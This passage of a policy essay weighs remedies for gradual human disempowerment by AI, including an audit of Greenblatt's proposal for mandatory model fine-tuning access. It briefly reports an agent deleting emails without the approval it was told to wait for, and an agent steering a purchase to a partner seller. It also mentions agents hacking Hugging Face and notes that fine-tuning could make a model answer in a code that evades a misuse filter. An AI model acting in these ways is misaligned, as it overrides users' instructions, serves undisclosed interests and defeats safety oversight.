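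Some of this evidence is disappearing. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. They recommend a central archive and a standard format for audits. An archive would also make enforcement easier, since the city has trouble spotting employers that disclose nothing.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by a consultancy that works on such audits. If employers publish many more audits in 2027, that would be some evidence that weak enforcement had been the problem, but it wouldn't show that applicants were better off.

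### Indicators of human influence

Evaluating a broader remedy, such as a tax meant to slow gradual disempowerment, would require a measure of how much influence people have. One obvious candidate is the share of national income that goes to workers, because when that share is large, workers can exert influence by withholding their labor.

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

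Workers' share of income can fall even when their total pay rises. The share was 51.4 percent a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). If total pay had then risen by 4 percent and all other income by just under 12 percent, the share would have fallen to 49.6 percent. Something like this seems to have happened, since pre-tax domestic profits rose by 23.4 percent.

The figure also doesn't show that AI was responsible. The share was 58 percent in 1980, so most of the fall came before companies used AI widely. The claim that AI caused most of the long decline therefore fails a hoop test. According to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), a related measure for businesses outside farming fell from 66.2 percent in 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, but it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions, the move of factory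 jobs abroad, and automation among the causes of the decline.

The claim that AI caused much of the latest fall is harder to dismiss. Workers' share of income fell 6.6 percentage points in the 45 years to 2025, and then 1.8 in a single year. The latest drop could be partly noise, since quarterly figures fluctuate and the government revises them. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, though there were signs that it was replacing some younger ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). AI could also lower the share without replacing anybody, if the companies that sell chips and models make enormous profits. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator could check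 whether the share fell fastest in the industries that adopted AI first, and whether those industries also cut staff.

The measured decline in labor's share also depends on how income is defined. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* notes that gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income rose by 92 percent and wages by 68 percent. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a housing shortage, which has little to do with anyone's power over an employer. But housing can't be the whole explanation, because the business measure is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

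A recovery in workers' share would be just as ambiguous. Suppose Congress taxed AI revenue in 2027 and the share rose to 51 percent in 2028. The tax could have caused the rise, but so could a recession, because profits usually fall faster than pay when the economy is doing badly. If the share kept falling instead, the tax might still have worked by slowing the decline.

Income is only a rough guide to influence. An employee who approves whatever the AI recommends may be well paid but has little influence over the decisions. It would be better to combine the national figure with more direct measures of each mechanism. For lending, these might be how often applicants contest a rejection and how often the lender changes a wrong decision as a result. For the state, an evaluator could track the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, since Drago and Laine expect governments to care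 less about citizens they don't depend on for money. Each of these measures can mislead by itself. For example, applicants will contest fewer rejections if the AI makes fewer mistakes, but also if they have given up.

### Weaknesses and safeguards

Evaluators tend to confirm the theory they are given. They start from the programme's own account of how it works, talk mostly to people who took part, and often depend on the programme for their fee, so they can easily find some evidence for every link and stop there. Mayne recommends robust theories of change to guard against bias, but this only works if the evaluator has said what would count against the theory. The institute should therefore fill in a table like the one for the three pieces of evidence before it asks for any documents. It could also pay someone with no stake in the result, perhaps a retired bank economist, to make the best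 case that the experiment changed nothing.

Rival explanations usually get less attention, partly because they take more work to investigate. Mayne considers primary research on outside factors unrealistic and asks only for reasonable efforts to gather what is available. That may be too lenient when one rival is strong. Suppose the institute learns that a consumer group asked for the same clause in the same month. The chance that the clause would appear after the meeting even if the experiment had no influence might then be 40 percent instead of 10, which would lower the probability that the institute's claim is true from 72 to 39 percent. One phone call to the consumer group could reveal its request. An evaluator who can't investigate every rival can pick the two or three most plausible, look for the traces each would have left, and reserve some interviews for people who had nothing to do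 with the programme.

Results may also come too late. The Comptroller's audit appeared almost two and a half years after New York began to enforce its law, and by then other legislatures were already writing their own. The early links can usually be checked much sooner than the final result. Twelve phone calls in the first month would have revealed the problem with complaints. Some evidence has to be collected before the rule starts, because nobody can test in 2029 how well reviewers worked in 2027.

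How much certainty is enough depends on the decision. A 72 percent chance that a new letter helped is enough for a supervisor who can withdraw it next month, but a legislature might want more before making an expensive duty permanent. In an essay in Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell's *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024), the evaluator Bob Williams asks why people write theories of change for programmes but not for evaluations. The institute could write a short one for its own evaluation. The supervisor can change the time per file at the yearly review, so if the results arrive a month after it, lenders will work to the old figure for another year.

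## Judging a published proposal: mandatory access to AI models

A reader can also run these checks on someone else's proposal before spending years on it. In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested requiring AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, so that everyone could have an AI adviser loyal to them. He wrote the post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, in about an hour and a half and called its ideas quick guesses, so it would be unfair to expect a finished plan. But it is more specific than most writing on gradual disempowerment, and its critics replied in detail.

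### The proposal at its strongest

Users can tell a leading AI model what they want, but the company that trained it decides whose interests it puts first. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can change whose interests the model puts first. Greenblatt proposes requiring companies to offer fine-tuning of the whole model, with enough access for outsiders to use the best current methods of aligning it. Inspectors would check that the company hadn't tampered with the service. Alternatively, the company would deposit its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) with secure third parties, who would run the service.

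Many firms could then sell versions of the same leading model and compete on how faithfully they served their users. Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where regulators have separated the network from the services that run on it, and to Chromium, the shared code beneath several web browsers. A personal AI adviser could invest someone's savings as skilfully as a rich person's advisers do, and could warn voters that they were about to lose control of their government.

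Mandatory access would spread power much as publishing the weights would, but with less danger, because whoever held the weights could still block work on bioweapons. Companies could earn roughly as much as before. The plan also doesn't depend on people staying economically useful, a period Greenblatt doubts anyone can extend by much. People would only have to use the votes and savings they already have while these still matter. Greenblatt thinks that would mostly solve the problem, but worries more about other risks from AI and wrote the list for people who worry about this one.

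### The five links

Greenblatt didn't write out a causal chain, but the post implies one like this:

1. Adoption: if a government or the industry adopts a rule of open access, then outsiders can customise the best models, because no developer can refuse them.
2. Access: if developers or third-party hosts provide deep access safely, then outsiders can change whom a model serves, because they can retrain it as well as instruct it.
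3. Building: if rival firms build advisers and compete for customers, then people can get one that is loyal to them, because a disloyal one would lose business.
4. Timing: if people use their advisers while they still have votes, wages and savings, then they can act on the advice, because others still need something from them.
5. Influence: if millions of people act on good advice, then they keep real influence, because they use their power as skilfully as companies and states use theirs.

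### Who would act

The proposal does poorly on the first question of the addressee test, because Greenblatt wants someone to "pass regulation or create a norm" without saying who. In the US, Congress would have to pass such a law. The closest bill so far is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would require online platforms with at least 50 million American users (a threshold reported by Tech Policy Press) to let people's chosen agents shop, post and change settings for them. Agents would have to avoid self-dealing, and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

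However, the bill would give agents access to platforms, whereas Greenblatt wants the people who build agents to have access to models. Under the bill, a small firm's agent could have access to every big online shop and still be limited to whatever version of the model the AI developer chose to sell.

The European Commission has gone further, but on access to phone features rather than AI models. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to features of Android phones, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Starting in July 2027, users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi. The order covers 11 features and came less than six months after proceedings opened, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The Commission could move this fast because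 the EU's Digital Markets Act already obliged Google to open Android. In 2023 the Commission placed eight Google services under that Act, none of them an AI model.

There is little sign that anyone who could require access to models wants to do so. Even Senator Josh Hawley's more general call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

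OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that hadn't used it before. In July it also shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. Perhaps too few customers wanted the service, which would also weaken a proposal that relies on firms wanting it.

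### Acting alone, and the number of consents

If Greenblatt is right that companies could profit about as much under open access, they aren't in a trap like the one in the ten-lender game, and one of them could open access first. OpenAI's retreat suggests that doing so would cost more than Greenblatt thinks. The only company to open its best model would also take all the blame if a customer removed the safeguards and hurt someone.

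A government with a large market could set terms for that market, as the EU did with Android. But a developer could respond by releasing its best model elsewhere or keeping it for internal use. Greenblatt's suggestion that companies release models more often would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. An American state would also face federal opposition, since the Trump administration was already trying to limit state AI rules in March, according to Roll Call (2026).

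A federal law would need to pass a committee and a full vote in each chamber, and would usually need the president's signature. The FTC would then have to write rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a technical standard. Somebody would have to set the limits on misuse, and somebody would have to approve the third-party hosts. If three leading developers also had to cooperate, the proposal would need twelve consents. If each had an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all twelve would be 28 percent.

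A single objection can block a bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that an objection blocked another of Warner's AI bills around the start of October. Warner's earlier bill with a similar scheme for delegating control of one's accounts dates from 2019, according to DLA Piper (2026), and still isn't law.

Even after a rule passes the vote, people whose consent is needed later can weaken it. Under the June draft of the bill, which Senator Mark Warner's office summarises in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), platforms could set their own security standards and turn away agents that failed them, though the agent's provider could appeal to the FTC. The law would take effect within a year even if the FTC hadn't finished its rules. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) add in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that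 developers wouldn't have to follow NIST's standard once it existed.

Google has already used the security argument in Europe, warning that giving outside apps deep Android permissions risked a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). A legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer found that the final order gave Google back some of the control that the April draft had taken away. The security concern may be sound, but it gives a company that must provide access a say in who is safe enough to get it.

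### Can outsiders build a loyal adviser?

Anyone who can retrain a model to serve its user can also try to retrain it to help with a weapon. To prevent this, Greenblatt proposes a separate layer of protection against misuse. This layer may fail, because a customer with access to the whole model could teach the model to answer in a code that the filter can't read. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, legislators will also be harder to persuade that more access is safe.

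One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that fine-tuning would achieve much even if it were safe, because models are already helpful and most people's useful personal data fits in an ordinary prompt. The commenter argued that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another commenter replied that competition between customised versions could lower prices and profits. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, expects that a model will need fine-tuning, not just instructions, to be really loyal to one person.

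A researcher could test this without a new law, because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. The researcher could build one adviser by giving the model instructions and another by fine-tuning it, then compare their loyalty. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* provides a test with 47 scenarios, but warns that the pass rates describe those scenarios and not agents in general.

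Personal agents have spread without any such rule. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have built their own agents into browsers and apps, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. No American rule requires these companies to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user never sees the cheaper offer, so has no reason to switch agents.

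That undermines the reason given in the building link, since competing firms lose customers only over disloyalty that the customers notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on firms that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. An independent agent can also serve its user badly. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted her emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

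The objection about capture also applies to this link. A third commenter pointed out that somebody would have to train the advisers and pay for the computing power used by people with no income. A government that ran such a system could require every adviser to obey the law first, which would seem reasonable, and then rewrite the law. This objection is stronger against a state service than against the market Greenblatt describes, but people who have lost their wages can't pay market prices, so the two may end up looking alike.

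In reply, another commenter argued that "the powers that be" are not one group, and that some would try to corrupt the system while others defended it, each with strong AI to help. Politics in 2026 gives this some support, since Hawley and the White House belong to the same party but disagree about regulating AI. But divided power also makes the system hard to set up. One objection was enough to stop Warner's bill.

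### Would good advice come in time, and would it be enough?

The critic who raised the issue of capture also thinks AI advisers will be weak until it is too late. The critic argues that while AI is still limited, a person with little time or expertise will lose to a corporation whose lawyers use the same AI better. Once AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, it will also be good enough to replace most people.

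This leaves out a lot of useful advice between those extremes. In the human review case, an adviser only has to notice that the rejection letter concerns somebody else's debt and tell the applicant how to ask for a review, which doesn't require outwitting the bank's lawyers. The objection is stronger when the other side fights back, as in a campaign over who controls the AI companies.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more general reply on timing, arguing that because the harm is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI to respond. That is plausible if the harm doesn't weaken their ability to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will.

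Even timely advice may not help people who have nothing to bargain with. The critic asks what an AI adviser could suggest to a manual worker whom robots outperform at everything. It could suggest quite a lot to a worker in a democracy today, who still has a vote and perhaps a union. Greenblatt wants people to negotiate while they still have power. The objection applies in full only to people who have already lost that power or never had much, such as those in a dictatorship funded by AI revenue.

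Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a different problem a few days after Greenblatt's post. Kulveit (2025) still thinks the AI delegates that *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends would help, but points out in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have AI too, and could afford better versions. An individual can sometimes outwit a big company today because the company also relies on human brains, but that advantage disappears when the company relies on the most expensive AI available instead.

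For illustration, Kulveit imagines that individuals have 60 percent of all agency, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. Suppose AI makes corporations and states five times as capable (the multipliers here are invented). If individuals gain no capability, their share falls to 23 percent. If advisers make individuals twice as capable, it falls to 38 percent. The advisers make a real difference, but individuals still end up with much less influence than they started with.

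Kulveit also expects that a company's AIs will share information and strategy easily, while millions of personal advisers with different goals will struggle to cooperate. A commenter replied that advisers whose users shared values could negotiate much better than people do. Another commenter proposed that the state give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate in something like a giant parliament. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. This adds a step to the theory of change, and nobody has yet said who would build such a state.

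### Which link decides the result

The table gives invented low and high odds for each link, assuming that the earlier links have held. The fourth column shows the odds that the whole chain holds if the link in that row has its low odds and all the others have their high odds.

| Link | Low | High | Whole chain if only this link is low | Evidence that would raise the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 5% | 25% | 2% | A bill or official consultation that covers fine-tuning |
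| Access | 40% | 80% | 5% | Expert testers fail to get help with weapons from models they have fine-tuned |
| Building | 50% | 90% | 5% | Independent advisers beat developers' own agents on tests with hidden conflicts of interest |
| Timing | 30% | 75% | 4% | People without technical training use advisers for appeals, savings and votes |
| Influence | 10% | 70% | 1% | People with advisers win more disputes, even against firms with stronger AI |

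The chain has about a 9 percent chance of holding if every link is at its high odds, and a 3 in 10,000 chance if every link is at its low odds. Influence affects the result most, because Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree most about it. Adoption comes next, and it would limit the chain to a 25 percent chance even if every other link were certain.

These figures are too crude because they are based on people either keeping or losing influence. An adviser that gets a wrongful loan refusal overturned is worth having even if companies and states keep gaining power.

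The mandate may also be unnecessary. If firms can build loyal advisers with the access that developers already sell, the plan no longer depends on the adoption and access links. Suppose the best-case chance of building them then falls from 90 to 60 percent, because firms can change less about the model. The chance that all three remaining links hold is still about 32 percent at best, more than three times the figure for the full chain.

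It therefore makes sense to test the building and influence links before campaigning for a mandate. A consumer group could give half of a few hundred rejected loan applicants an independent adviser and the other half a leaflet, then compare how many decisions the lenders changed. If the adviser made less difference at lenders with better AI, that would support Kulveit's argument. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AIs of different strengths bargain, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. A research funder could pay for that work without anybody else's consent.

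If the AI AGENT Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it. That would be a good time to make registration depend on meeting NIST's standard, as Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend.

### Scoring what a policy emphasises

Auditing one proposal this way takes days, and American legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that scores a policy's text on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a weighted list of topics. Under safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25 percent of the score and whistleblower protection counts for 10 percent.

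The software splits a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage and each topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software measures how similar each passage is to each topic. The closest passage determines the policy's score for that topic. Carvão and colleagues built the topic lists using 24 expert interviews and 91 policies, then tried the software on 883 more documents.

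Carvão and colleagues' method scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, the law behind the Android order, about 50 out of 100 on antitrust and 39 on industrial policy. Two commercial chatbots given the same topics scored it 100 on antitrust and almost 0 on industrial policy. The researchers argue that their method detects secondary aims the chatbots miss, but acknowledge that it may also bunch scores in the middle.

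They say that the scores measure emphasis, not effectiveness. The software can't tell whether a passage promotes something, restricts it or exempts someone from it. A bill that forced developers to open their models might therefore get about the same interoperability score as a bill that excused them from doing so. One of the experts suggested adding a line on enforcement to every list.

A document can emphasize a topic heavily and still have little effect. Colorado's AI Act covered the topics within its category more broadly than any other document in the set, scoring above 67 on three of the five topics under civil and human rights, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

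The software would still be useful at the start of an audit. Someone who liked Greenblatt's idea could search hundreds of bills for language on interoperability and find the legislators who already care about it. The weights are judgements, as are the odds in the table above. Carvão and colleagues publish their weights so that others can change them, and anyone who audits a proposal should publish the odds for the same reason.

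### A checklist of common gaps

A reader can find many of the gaps in a proposal in one sitting, by looking for these signs.

| Gap | How it shows |
|---|---|
| No addressee | "We", "society" or "policymakers" should act |
| A power that doesn't quite fit | The office can regulate something similar, such as phones, but not the thing in question |
| No motive | The author explains why the world needs the measure, but not why this official or firm would want it |
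| No date | The recommendation would read the same a year later |
| Missing middle | The problem and the goal get many pages, and the steps between them get a sentence |
| Evidence for one link only | Nearly all the references support the diagnosis or the first step |
| Collective action trap | Each firm should hold back, whatever its rivals do |
| Uncounted consents | "Pass a law" is a single step |
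| No opponents | Nobody in the plan loses money or power, or those who do never respond |
| Compliance on paper | A published policy, a signature or a registration counts as success |
| Circular remedy | People need the influence they are losing in order to get the measure that would protect it |
| No way to fail | No result would lead the author to change the plan |
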